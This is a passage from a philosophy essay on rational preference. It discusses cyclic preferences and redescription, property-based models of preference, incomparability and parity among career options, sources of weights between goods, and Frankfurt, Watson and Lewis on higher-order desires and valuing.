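James Dreier, who hoped to defend the moderate view, replied in 1996 that Maurice himself can supply the limit. We should ask him whether he cares how going mountaineering relates to the alternative of staying at home. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or noticed but doesn't care about any such relation, then they are irrational. Dreier's test is to ask which Maurice would prefer: going mountaineering, or staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Maurice can't face this choice in practice, but his answer shows whether the fear of looking like a coward is what keeps him from staying at home.

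Mamou argues that people can fail Dreier's test and still be rational. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed home. She has no reason to rank staying home when she could have gone to Rome above mountaineering, so she fails the test. Yet her choices make sense if we treat Rome, rather than home, as two different options depending on the alternative. She ranks Rome highest when the alternative is mountaineering, followed by mountaineering, then home, and lastly Rome when the alternative is home.

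Mamou also thinks that passing the test isn't enough. Alanis resembles Mauricette, except that she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than she enjoys skiing. She would therefore rather stay at home, having been offered Rome, than go mountaineering, so she passes. But Mamou thinks her cycle is explained by how she feels about Rome when she could have stayed at home, which the test doesn't detect. This case is less convincing than Mauricette's, because Alanis does care about how staying at home is related to the alternative, which is the kind of concern Dreier wanted to find.

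Dreier could extend his test to every relation between the options. Mamou objects that the agent would then have too much to check. Each of Maurice's three holidays has two versions, depending on the alternative, which makes six options and fifteen pairs. Only three of these pairs are choices he could face, so he would also have to consider twelve that he could never face. But a critic needn't ask about all twelve. It seems enough for Maurice to point to one difference that he cares about and that removes the cycle.

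The more serious limitation of Dreier's reply is that it concedes much of what Broome claims. Maurice's choices show that he is irrational only in combination with what he cares about. Someone who made the same choices but sincerely cared about the colour of the travel agent's clothes would satisfy transitivity. Transitivity still rules out those choices for someone who cares only about the destinations, and a moderate Humean may be satisfied with that.

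Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives a similar defence. He agrees with Broome that transitivity rules out nothing unless people must sometimes be indifferent between options. But he argues that this requirement can come from a person's own commitments, such as a commitment to treat people impartially, rather than from rationality. If Maurice has resolved to ignore what others think of his courage, he should be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his cyclic preferences are inconsistent. Rationality doesn't require him to make this resolution, but a critic who appeals to it needs some evidence that he did, and his choices suggest that he didn't.

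In 1991, Philip Pettit proposed starting from the reasons people have for their preferences. Suppose John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Going has the property of being a visit to the cinema, which makes him want to go, and the property of disappointing his mother, which makes him want not to. Pettit argues that properties like these are what move people. Decision theorists start from attitudes to whole outcomes and have no account of when two outcomes are the same. He thinks they need one based on properties and on our everyday understanding of why people act.

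This helps to explain Maurice's distinction, since looking like a coward is a property that could clearly move someone. But it doesn't by itself limit redescription. "Being at home when the alternative was Rome" is also a property, and Maurice could use it to split his options without mentioning cowardice. To exclude it, Pettit needs a psychological claim about what moves Maurice, or a judgement about what ought to move him. Mamou finds Pettit's appeal to everyday psychology unsupported.

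Mamou's own reply is that Broome expects too much of decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage required the description of a decision to include everything relevant. A textbook bet on the colour of a ball assumes that the bettor cares only about the money. If he would also enjoy seeing a red ball, the description should include that. In Maurice's case, the three-option and four-option descriptions can't both be right. He is irrational if three options cover everything he cares about, but not if it takes four. Decision theory doesn't settle which description is correct. Mamou concludes that the moderate Humean, who makes a claim only about preferences under a given description, needn't accept or reject Broome's limits.

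He applies the same point to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the choice is between a programme under which 400 people will die and one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will, most people prefer the gamble. The two choices are the same if only the number of deaths matters. To call people inconsistent, a critic has to assume that they don't care about the difference between being saved and not dying. That assumption seems safe, but it seems much less safe to assume that Maurice doesn't care about cowardice.

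Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory can account for Maurice's choices with preferences that are transitive at each moment. In it, the desirability of an option is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities, and the result is the same however finely we divide the option. Suppose Maurice gives Rome a desirability of 7, mountaineering 4, staying at home without looking cowardly 10, and staying at home and looking cowardly 0. If he thinks staying at home is as likely as not to look cowardly, its desirability is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, between Rome and mountaineering. If he learns that Rome is the only alternative, the desirability of staying at home rises to 10 and he stays. If he learns that mountaineering is the alternative, it falls to 0 and he goes. But Mamou points out that we still need to know whether "home" was an adequate description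 of what he was choosing, and when to include a feature such as cowardice.

Mamou's reply defends the moderate Humean by narrowing her position. He acknowledges that it doesn't rule out an anti-Humean argument about which descriptions are acceptable. The friend still needs to know which description to use before he can tell Maurice that his preferences are irrational.

### Deriving preferences from properties

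Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2010) present a formal model of how preferences depend on properties in *Where do preferences come from?* They assume that an agent forms her preferences by focusing on some properties of the options and ignoring the rest. The properties she focuses on make up her *motivational state*, which can change from one situation to another. She also has a *weighing relation*, a fixed ranking of sets of properties. To compare two options, she considers only the motivating properties that each option has, and prefers the option whose set of these properties ranks higher.

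Suppose a woman is choosing between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. In Dietrich and List's example, the agent ranks being both sweet and healthy first, then being only healthy, then being only sweet, and having neither property last. Her preference then depends on which properties motivate her:

| Properties that motivate her | Sweet cake's set | Healthy cake's set | Her preference |
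|---|---|---|---|
| sweetness and health | {sweet} | {healthy} | the healthy cake |
| sweetness only | {sweet} | { } | the sweet cake |
| health only | { } | {healthy} | the healthy cake |
| neither | { } | { } | indifferent |

Her preference reverses when she stops thinking about health, although she hasn't learned anything new about the cakes and her ranking of sets hasn't changed.

Dietrich and List prove that preferences have this structure whenever they meet two conditions. The agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if a new property starts to motivate her, it mustn't change her preference between two options that both lack it. (The proof also assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate her, the properties they have in common could do so on their own.)

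Dietrich and List argue that their model makes testable predictions once we add an assumption about the agent. This is their reply to the worry that, with so much freedom to choose properties, the model could fit any behaviour, which would be Broome's problem again. For example, if we assume that at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, she has at most 2³ = 8 sets of properties to rank, so the assumption is false if she ranks nine cakes without any ties.

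The model can also represent Maurice. In a later paper, Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow the motivating properties to include ones that depend on the context, such as whether an option breaks a social norm. Suppose home is comfortable, Rome is cultured and mountaineering is adventurous, and that staying at home also looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Maurice's choices then follow from this ranking:

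{comfortable} > {cultured} > {adventurous} > {comfortable, cowardly}

If looking cowardly didn't motivate Maurice, he would have to rank {comfortable} above {cultured}, {cultured} above {adventurous}, and {adventurous} above {comfortable}. These rankings are not transitive, so he would be inconsistent. On this model, as on Dreier's view, the verdict therefore depends on what Maurice cares about.

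This makes it easier to see what a critic might be objecting to. He might say that the healthy cake isn't healthy, which is a criticism of a belief and one that Hume would allow. He might say that the woman's preference doesn't follow from her ranking and the properties that motivate her, which is a charge of inconsistency. Dietrich and List add two criticisms of a more substantive kind:

- The wrong properties motivate her, for example if she ignores her health.
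- She gives properties the wrong weight, for example if she considers both health and sweetness but ranks sweetness higher.

Both need a standard that the model doesn't supply. Dietrich and List show that the model can express several such standards. On a self-interest theory, only properties that affect the agent herself are relevant, while on a utilitarian theory everyone's welfare is relevant and the ranking depends on the total. A critic can use the model to say where he thinks the woman has gone wrong, but he has to argue for his standard separately.

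Even if a person considers every property that could motivate her, the resulting preference may not be better than one based on fewer properties. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine would reverse his preference against drinking. He might well be aware of more properties in the bar than outside it, but most of us would still trust the preference he has outside.

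Dietrich and List also leave open what the weighing relation is. It might be only a disposition to prefer options with some properties to options with others, or it might consist of the agent's judgements about which sets of properties are better, in which case she could presumably be mistaken. The model works the same way on both interpretations. It also allows for an agent who can't rank some sets of properties against each other, and whose preferences would then have gaps.

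## Ranking options that serve different ends

Dietrich and List's model starts with an agent who already ranks sets of properties. The woman with two job offers doesn't have such a ranking yet. Suppose she scores each post out of ten:

| | Helping others | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 | 2 |
| Studio | 3 | 7 |

To combine the scores she needs a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for helping, which leaves 1 − *w* for free time. The totals are then

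hospital: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 6w + 2

studio: 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w

Both totals are 5 when *w* is 0.5. The hospital ranks first at any higher weight and the studio at any lower one. The four scores don't determine *w*, so she and a colleague could agree on every score and still rank the posts differently.

The weight on helping sets a rate of exchange between helping and free time. At 0.5, a point of helping is worth one point of free time, and at 0.6 it is worth one and a half. The rate also depends on how she drew up the scales. If she doubled both free-time scores, the two jobs' totals would be equal at a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, although neither job had changed.

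A fixed rate is a simplification because, as Koons points out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, the tenth hour of play in a day is worth much less than the first hour of work, and vice versa. But allowing for this would add more weights to explain, so a fixed rate will do here.

### A small improvement

Suppose the woman can't narrow *w* down to one number. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 seem wrong to her, but every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 seems acceptable. Neither post scores higher at every weight she accepts, since the studio leads by 5.4 to 4.4 at 0.4 and the hospital leads by 5.6 to 4.6 at 0.6.

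The posts are not equal either, because if they were, any improvement to one should make that one better. Suppose the hospital shortens its shifts a little, which raises its free-time score from 2 to 2.3. This improves the hospital post at every weight she accepts, but at a weight of 0.4 it still scores lower than the studio, 4.58 to 5.4. Its free-time score would have to rise above about 3.7 for it to beat the studio at every weight she accepts.

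The small-improvement test can show that two options are not equally good even when neither is better. If they were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. So if a slightly improved version of one is still not better than the other, the two were not equal. Joseph Raz used the example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly more successful legal career wouldn't clearly be better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the same argument about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version that he attributed to Howard Raiffa.

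The test shows that the woman doesn't treat the posts as equal, but it is less clear how the posts themselves compare. One may be better without her being able to tell. Or "better" may be vague in the way "bald" is, with borderline cases that counting hairs would not settle. James Griffin and John Broome both explain cases like hers by vagueness. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but he relies on a principle to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples.

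If the woman is merely ignorant, there is a correct ranking and she could get it wrong. If "better" is vague here, the friend can't show that either ranking is wrong, however much he learns about the posts.

*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) suggests that cases of this form threaten rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete. A complete ranking would be inconsistent because it would have to rank the studio equal to both versions of the hospital post while ranking one of those versions above the other.

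### Must a rational person rank everything?

In symbols, the *completeness* axiom is that, for any options X and Y,

X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X,

where "≿" means "is at least as preferred as". A person is indifferent when both hold and has a *preferential gap* when neither does. The woman has a gap between the hospital and the studio.

The economist Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires completeness, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) recounts. He described someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the lottery if tea is likely. There needn't be an exact probability at which this person switches.

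Some defenders of completeness reply that people make choices in the end. The woman will take one post or the other. But she might choose by tossing a coin, which wouldn't show that she ranked the post she took higher. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions this defence and finds it strange to exclude indecision from a theory meant to describe people's tastes. A theory meant only to describe consistent choices might have more reason to exclude it.

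A more ambitious defence uses a money pump. Suppose the woman has accepted the hospital post and someone lets her swap it for the studio. She then swaps the studio for a hospital post with slightly less free time. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse post than the one she started with.

She was free to refuse the second swap, which makes this weaker than the pump against Maurice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks that her mistake would be to accept the first one. It couldn't lead to anything she preferred to the hospital, and it might lead to something worse. He uses this principle of precaution to construct a pump that she can't escape so easily. In a version with the two posts, a recruiter tells the woman that she will receive four offers in turn and may accept one at most:

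1. the hospital, with a free-time score of 1.9
2. the hospital, with a free-time score of 1.8
3. the studio
4. the studio, with a free-time score of 6.9

If she refuses every offer, she keeps the hospital post, with its free-time score of 2. She plans by working backwards from the last offer. Because she has a gap between the hospital post and the worse studio job, she might accept the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the worse studio job, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the studio. So Precaution requires her to accept the third offer.

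So if she refuses the second offer, she will get the studio. She has a gap between the studio and the hospital at 1.8, so she might accept or refuse that offer. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the hospital at 1.8, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to the hospital at 1.9. By the same principle, she should accept the first offer. But she could have kept the better post by refusing every offer.

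She can't just refuse every offer if, as Gustafsson assumes, only the options still open to a person should affect her choice. By the time the fourth offer arrives, the better studio job is gone, so he sees nothing irrational in her taking the worse one. She has to allow for that possibility when she plans.

Without that assumption, she could make it a rule never to accept anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After refusing the third offer she would refuse the fourth as well, so it would be safe to refuse the first. Gustafsson regards an option the woman has turned down as a sunk cost. Letting sunk costs influence a decision is normally foolish because it leads people to choose things they like less, but the woman uses her rule to choose between options only when she prefers neither.

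Broome has defended a similar attitude to careers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any less successful career in music, and should stick to law if one of those careers comes up later. He allows her to change her mind, as long as she disowns her earlier decision.

Gustafsson also assumes that a sequence of choices is irrational only if one of the choices, or one of the attitudes behind them, is irrational. Wlodek Rabinowicz has questioned this. A weight of 0.4 supports swapping the hospital for the studio, and a weight of 0.6 supports swapping the studio for a slightly worse hospital post, but no weight supports both swaps. So the pair may be irrational even if neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that a fault in the whole sequence wouldn't guide her at any moment when she has to choose. But she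 can remember her earlier choices, so this isn't a serious problem.

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* usefully distinguishes theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, from the conclusions of money-pump arguments, which depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. The money-pump argument for completeness assumes that people should ignore the options they have turned down, which is easy to doubt.

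Preferential gaps do cause difficulties when risk is involved. Decision theorists usually represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and count a person as preferring one lottery to another when its expected utility is higher on every function in the set. Suppose each acceptable weight gives the woman one such function, and a clinic offers her a third job that scores 5 for helping and 4.5 for free time, for a total of 4.5 + 0.5w. The hospital and the studio each score lower than the clinic at some weight in her range, so she prefers neither to the clinic. But a coin toss between them has an expected total of 4.5 + w, which is higher than the clinic's total at every weight. She therefore prefers the toss to the clinic, although she doesn't prefer either of the jobs she might win to the clinic.

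*Negative dominance* rules this out. This principle requires that when a person prefers one lottery to another, she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that if a person's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom. Someone with such gaps in her preferences may therefore have to give up one of the two. That is a drawback, but it isn't obvious that she should avoid it by inventing a preference between the hospital and the studio.

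Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Completeness therefore doesn't require people to have already formed an opinion about every pair of possible options, which nobody could do, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. But the woman has compared the posts, and her method hasn't produced an answer.

### Parity and permissible preferences

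If the woman can't rank the posts, it isn't obvious how she could justify taking either. Amartya Sen distinguished two standards she might use. *Optimization* requires her to choose something at least as good as every alternative. *Maximization* only requires her to choose something that isn't worse than any alternative, so either post meets that standard.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable, so widespread incomparability would leave people without rational guidance for much of their lives. But she doesn't think any options are incomparable. She thinks people believe some are because they assume that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. She adds a fourth possibility, that they are *on a par*.

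Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other. If Mozart had lived a little longer and composed another Requiem, he would have been slightly greater but still not clearly more creative than Michelangelo, so the two artists aren't equal either. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and then a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, ending with Michelangelo. No step seems large enough to turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

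Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, isn't convinced by this. Removing one hair doesn't seem to make a man bald, but a long enough series of removals does. Similarly, comparability might fade out somewhere in the middle of the series without a sharp break. But he thinks parity is at least possible, and he explains it by developing a proposal of Joshua Gert's. On this account, to compare the value of two things is to make a claim about which preferences are rational:

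| How the posts compare | Which attitudes are rational |
|---|---|
| The hospital is better | Only a preference for the hospital |
| They are equally good | Only indifference |
| They are on a par | A preference for the hospital is permissible, and so is a preference for the studio |
| They are incomparable | Neither a preference nor indifference |

The account fits the scored example if we treat each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as giving one permissible ranking. The improved hospital post beats the original in all of these rankings, so it is better. The hospital beats the studio in some and loses in others, so the two posts are on a par. The improved hospital post is on a par with the studio for the same reason. (Rabinowicz's full scheme also has room for cases in which it is permissible, but not required, to have no preference. It yields fifteen possible relations in all.)

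A person can have a definite preference between options that are on a par. Someone whose weight is 0.45 prefers the studio, while her sister, whose weight is 0.55, prefers the hospital, and neither is making a mistake. If the posts are on a par, the friend can't criticize the woman for preferring either one, even if he would choose differently.

The range of weights at first described what one woman found acceptable, but on Rabinowicz's account it has to describe what is rationally permissible. His model doesn't explain where the limits come from. A Humean might say that they reflect the attitudes of the person choosing, in which case a colleague who is comfortable with a weight of 0.95 has a different range and isn't wrong. To criticize the colleague, someone would have to show that the limits apply to her whatever she wants.

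### Where a weight could come from

An engineer could program a weight of 0.5 into a machine, which would produce a ranking but would not show that the weight was right. People have looked to several sources to justify a weight.

The most obvious source of the weights is the strength of a person's desires. If the woman wants a point of helping one and a half times as much as she wants a point of free time, the weights are 0.6 for helping and 0.4 for free time. But "strength" might mean how intense a desire feels or how much it moves her to act. These can differ, because what Hume called calm desires can move a person strongly while hardly being felt.

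Felt intensity is an awkward guide because it varies over time. A desire for free time may be much more intense on a Friday evening than on a Monday morning. Koons also points out that a person can have different feelings that support different options. The woman may feel more attracted to the studio now, expect more pleasure from the hospital, and expect to regret turning down the studio. She would need another set of weights to combine these feelings.

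If strength means power to move her, we can avoid that problem by looking at what she does. But then whatever she chooses will seem to have had the stronger desire behind it, so she can't use the weight to decide what to choose. On either interpretation, she can be mistaken about how strongly she wants something, but wanting it that strongly isn't a mistake. A weight based on strength of desire describes what she wants. Koons thinks that feelings matter only as evidence that something would be good for us. If so, they could mislead her about the right weight, but the goods would determine it.

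#### A value that includes both ends

Chang calls the respect in which two things are compared a *covering value*. For the two posts, this might be goodness as a career, which includes both helping others and having free time. There is often no word for this value, and in later work she writes of "nameless" values that combine the relevant considerations.

It isn't clear that naming a covering value gives the woman a weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Chang as saying that "goodness of career" may be nothing more than a list of relevant considerations. With only such a list, the woman would know to consider helping and free time but not how to trade one for the other. To settle anything, a covering value has to include something about those trade-offs. Chang's thesis suggests how it could, since she argues that a value's structure consists partly of facts about which things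 have more of it.

We can see this in easy comparisons. Suppose the studio's hours get so bad that it scores 3 for free time as well as 3 for helping. It still offers slightly more free time than the hospital, but the hospital ranks higher if helping gets any weight above one-sixth. Someone who ranked the studio higher would probably have a poor idea of what makes a career good, so her weight would be a mistake and not just an unusual taste.

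Comparisons like this one may rule out very low and very high weights without determining an exact one. After careful reflection on good careers, every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 might still be possible. Donald Regan would expect a definite answer, because he thinks that for any two sufficiently well-specified things, either one is better or they are exactly equally good.

#### Deliberation and experience

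Elijah Millgram argues that people don't need a common scale before they start to deliberate, because deliberation can produce one as they learn from experience how much different things matter. Suppose the woman works at the hospital for one winter. She misses her evenings less than she expected and cares more about helping patients than she expected. By spring she may have settled on a weight of 0.6 without applying any formula.

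A weight she reached this way could be mistaken, because one winter is a small sample and her colleagues may have been unusually pleasant. She can revise the weight after further experience.

It is harder to say what the experience is evidence of. If it shows her how much helping people really matters, the weight she gives it could be wrong even if she remained happy with that weight for the rest of her life. If it only shows her how she responds to this kind of work, the right weight is the one that accurately forecasts her own desires. She may also have learned nothing from the winter on the ward and simply been changed by it, like the readers of Carlsmith's imaginary novel.

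Koons has a view of the first kind. He follows Aristotle and Aquinas in thinking that practical wisdom includes the ability to recognize which goods matter more in a particular situation. A courageous person, for example, knows when a risk is worth taking. She learns this from experience and may be unable to state it as a rule. On this view people can weigh goods badly, although it may take another experienced person to tell them so.

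#### Choice and commitment

Raz thinks that reasons sometimes don't determine which option to choose. If there are good reasons for both posts and neither set defeats the other, the woman is justified in taking either, and her will decides which one she takes. He thinks this happens often enough to give people considerable freedom in shaping their lives.

Chang also distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from the facts, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When the posts are on a par, the woman can commit herself to the hospital, which gives her a reason to prefer it. If she then gets the chance to swap it for the studio, her commitment counts against the swap. This helps explain why people don't drift from career to career and end up worse off.

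In effect, she chooses her weight rather than reporting what she already wanted. A weight of 0.6 can't be mistaken if it is in the permissible range, since there was no single correct weight. But will-based reasons apply only when given reasons have failed to settle the matter, so committing herself to 0.95 would still be a mistake if given reasons rule it out.

John Finnis makes a similar proposal, and Koons objects that a person can always cancel a commitment. If the woman can drop her priority for helping whenever she likes, it is hard to see how it could bind her. She might say that keeping her commitments is a good in itself, but then she has one more good to weigh against the others. The objection has some force against a critic who tells her that she must stay at the hospital. It matters less if she only wants guidance, because until she gives up the commitment it can guide her, and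 her friend can point out when she is acting against it.

Assigning weights is also sometimes inappropriate. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant at the offer. Raz thinks that refusing to compare the value of companionship with that of money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship, so someone who would trade companionship for money has chosen a life without such a relationship. He doesn't explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than the money, because that would imply that people who accept the offer act against reason, and he doesn't think they do.

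Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, accepts something similar about morality as a whole. He thinks morality as most of us know it presupposes incommensurability, whose role he compares to that of Hart's basic rule in law.

### Basic goods without a common measure

The natural-law theorists Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle take a more radical position. They hold that there are seven or eight basic goods, including life and health, knowledge, play, friendship and aesthetic experience. Each gives people reasons to act, and anyone who thinks practically can see that it is good. But they deny that any basic good, considered as such, is better than another. Robert George adds that there is no objective standard for weighing particular instances of these goods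 against each other in a choice.

The hospital serves life and health, while the studio leaves more time for play and friendship. On this view the woman has good reasons to take either post, but no weight for combining them is objectively right. Learning more about the goods wouldn't narrow her range, and nothing about them would make 0.5 a better weight than 0.95. Finnis thinks the same can happen within one basic good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday, for example, each have an appeal the other lacks.

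The natural-law theorists do allow people to rank such options in other ways. As Koons explains, they recognize four:

- A person can follow her feelings, as when she chooses jazz because it attracts her more than classical music.
- She can follow a commitment that she has already made to a certain kind of life.
- She can reject an option because it would violate a moral norm.
- She can prefer one good because others depend on it, as when she looks after her health so that she can enjoy music for longer.

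A critic who accepts this view can therefore tell the woman that she is breaking a promise to the studio, or that exhaustion at the hospital will soon leave her unable to help anyone. But if she could take either post without breaking a moral norm and has made no mistake about the facts, he can't tell her that she has given helping too much weight. He can only remind her of her own feelings and commitments.

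Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen defend the view by appealing to free choice. If a person is free, she must be able to choose either of two options, and each choice must make sense. They argue that it wouldn't make sense for her to choose an option she saw was worse. So when she chooses freely, she can't see either option as better. Her choice makes the options commensurable by setting a priority that she didn't have before.

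Koons finds several gaps in this argument. At most it applies to free choices, and some defenders of free will think that people make only a few of these in their lives. Even when a choice is free, the options only have to be unranked as the person understands them, so one may be better without her knowing it. Or she may have chosen the worse option because she concentrated on some of its features when she could have considered others. If so, the friend can criticize her for not thinking about the night shifts, even though she chose freely.

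Koons also suggests his own argument for incomparability and then rejects it. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one meets all of a short list of plausible conditions. We might treat goods as voters, with each good voting for the option that contains more of it. Helping would vote for the hospital and free time for the studio. But one of Arrow's conditions lets the result depend only on which option contains more of each good, not on how much more. Anyone who thinks goods can be measured even roughly can reject this condition. The woman's scores violate it, since 8 against 3 counts for more than 4 against 3.

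Koons agrees with the natural-law theorists that no single scale measures all goods, but he rejects their claim that different goods can never be objectively compared. He thinks saving a child's life is obviously better than a trivial amount of play, and that we can see this without measuring both in a common unit. The natural-law theorists can't easily object to his relying on what we simply see, because they rely on it themselves when they claim that the basic goods are good.

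Koons proposes two ways to explain such comparisons. One compares how fully each good is present, so that an excellent instance of one good is normally better than a very slight instance of another. The other ranks goods by the kind of life they belong to, so that scientific knowledge is higher than sense perception, and union with God is higher than both. The first proposal is easier to accept without his metaphysics. It also doesn't require exact weights, since it leaves two excellent lives of very different kinds unranked.

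Koons also thinks Finnis's own account of a good life requires some comparisons. Finnis asks people to bring their choices into harmony with all the basic goods together. If this means a person who works every waking hour should give up some work for friendship, then one combination of goods is more reasonable than another because it is better balanced. Koons concludes that Finnis has chosen "truth over consistency".

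If Koons is right, the friend can do more than remind the woman of her feelings and commitments. He can tell her that a weight of 0.95 would require her to give up every friendship to make her patients slightly more comfortable, and that this would be a mistake even if she had committed herself to it. He may still have no grounds for criticizing a weight of 0.4 or 0.6.

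## Judging a desire by the agent's own values

Even if the friend has no view about how much free time is worth, he may be able to criticize one of the woman's desires by appealing to her other attitudes. Suppose the studio attracts her partly because a former classmate who used to look down on her would envy her. She wants to be envied but is ashamed of wanting it. The friend can tell her to leave the classmate out of her decision, and she can't reply that his standard has nothing to do with her. She might still ask why he sides with her shame rather than her desire, since both are hers.

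### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known example of a person at odds with his own desire. A drug addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He hates his addiction and wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does, but his craving is stronger and he takes the drug.

A *higher-order desire* is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. The addict has the kind Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines this as wanting something to be your will, where your will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. People can also want to have a desire without wanting it to lead to action. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but has no wish to take it.

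Frankfurt contrasted the unwilling addict with a *wanton*, who has no second-order volitions. A wanton addict may feel the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought that only the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt concluded that the unwilling addict's will is not free. He was explaining freedom of the will, however, and a desire can be unfree without being irrational.

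Anyone who uses Frankfurt's idea to criticize desires must answer an objection from Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is only another desire. The addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. Watson argued that this third desire adds to the conflict without giving any of the desires special standing. A person could be a wanton about his higher-order desires too. If he needs a third-order desire to give the second-order one authority, he will presumably need a fourth-order desire to support the third.

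Frankfurt expected this worry. He thought a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question remains about what he wants at higher orders. This stops the regress, but Watson found the stopping place arbitrary. If a person can end the series by committing himself to a second-order desire, he could just as well have committed himself directly to refraining from the drug, and moving to higher orders would have achieved nothing.

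Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed deliberation. People deciding what to do normally start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, and only rarely ask which of their desires they want to act on. He therefore distinguished two systems in an agent. Her *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what it would be best to do. Her *motivational system* consists of the considerations that move her to act. An agent can be strongly moved by a desire that plays no part in her judgement of what is best.

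Hubin repeats two of Watson's examples. A normally loving mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother sees nothing at all in favour of drowning the child, however strong her urge is. Similarly, the woman's wish to be envied can draw her towards the studio without making her judge the studio to be any better.

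This is a more natural description of her than Frankfurt's, but it leaves open what her valuing consists of. If it consists of beliefs about what is good, we still need an explanation of why her desires should follow those beliefs. If it is a kind of motive, Watson's objection to Frankfurt seems to apply to his own view. In 1987 Watson raised a different doubt about his view, pointing out that a person can wholeheartedly do something because it is fun or thrilling, even though she doesn't judge it best.

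### Lewis's account of valuing

The philosopher David Lewis thought that valuing is a kind of desire. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. More precisely, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions.

Nolan (2021) sets out in *What Would Lewis Do?* how Lewis completed this definition. To value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which people imagine as fully as they can what the thing would be like. "We" are the people who share the speaker's relevant dispositions. If nobody else shares them, a speaker who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself.

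On this account the unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, because he doesn't desire to desire it. The woman doesn't value being envied either. But she might value something that isn't a value for her. Suppose she thinks she isn't ambitious enough and wishes she wanted promotion more. She then desires to desire promotion, so she values it. If fully imagining a life of promotions would end that wish, then promotion isn't a value for her, and she is mistaken to value it.

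Lewis therefore allows more criticism than Frankfurt does, because the friend can question what the woman values as well as what she wants. His method resembles the full-information tests that Brandt and others applied to desires, but he applied it to desires about desires. He could also explain why values motivate people. Someone who wants to desire a thing will pursue it if she does desire it, and will at least wish she desired it if she doesn't.

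Lewis's theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, which might have been different. He denied that the theory quite implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort". If it did imply this, humiliating strangers would have been a value if people had been disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

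His discomfort is understandable. We could make the word "value" refer to what people in our world are disposed to value, so that humiliation would not count as a value even in a world where everyone favoured it. But the people in that world could define their word in the same way, and by their definition it would be a value. Neither group could point to a mistake the other had made.

*Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) raises a related puzzle. We ask whether things are valuable in order to criticize what people care about. But to find out whether something is valuable for its own sake, we get clear about what it is like and see whether we respond with the feelings and motives of someone who values it. Those responses come from the same kind of attitude that we set out to criticize, so it is puzzling how it can make sense to rely on them.

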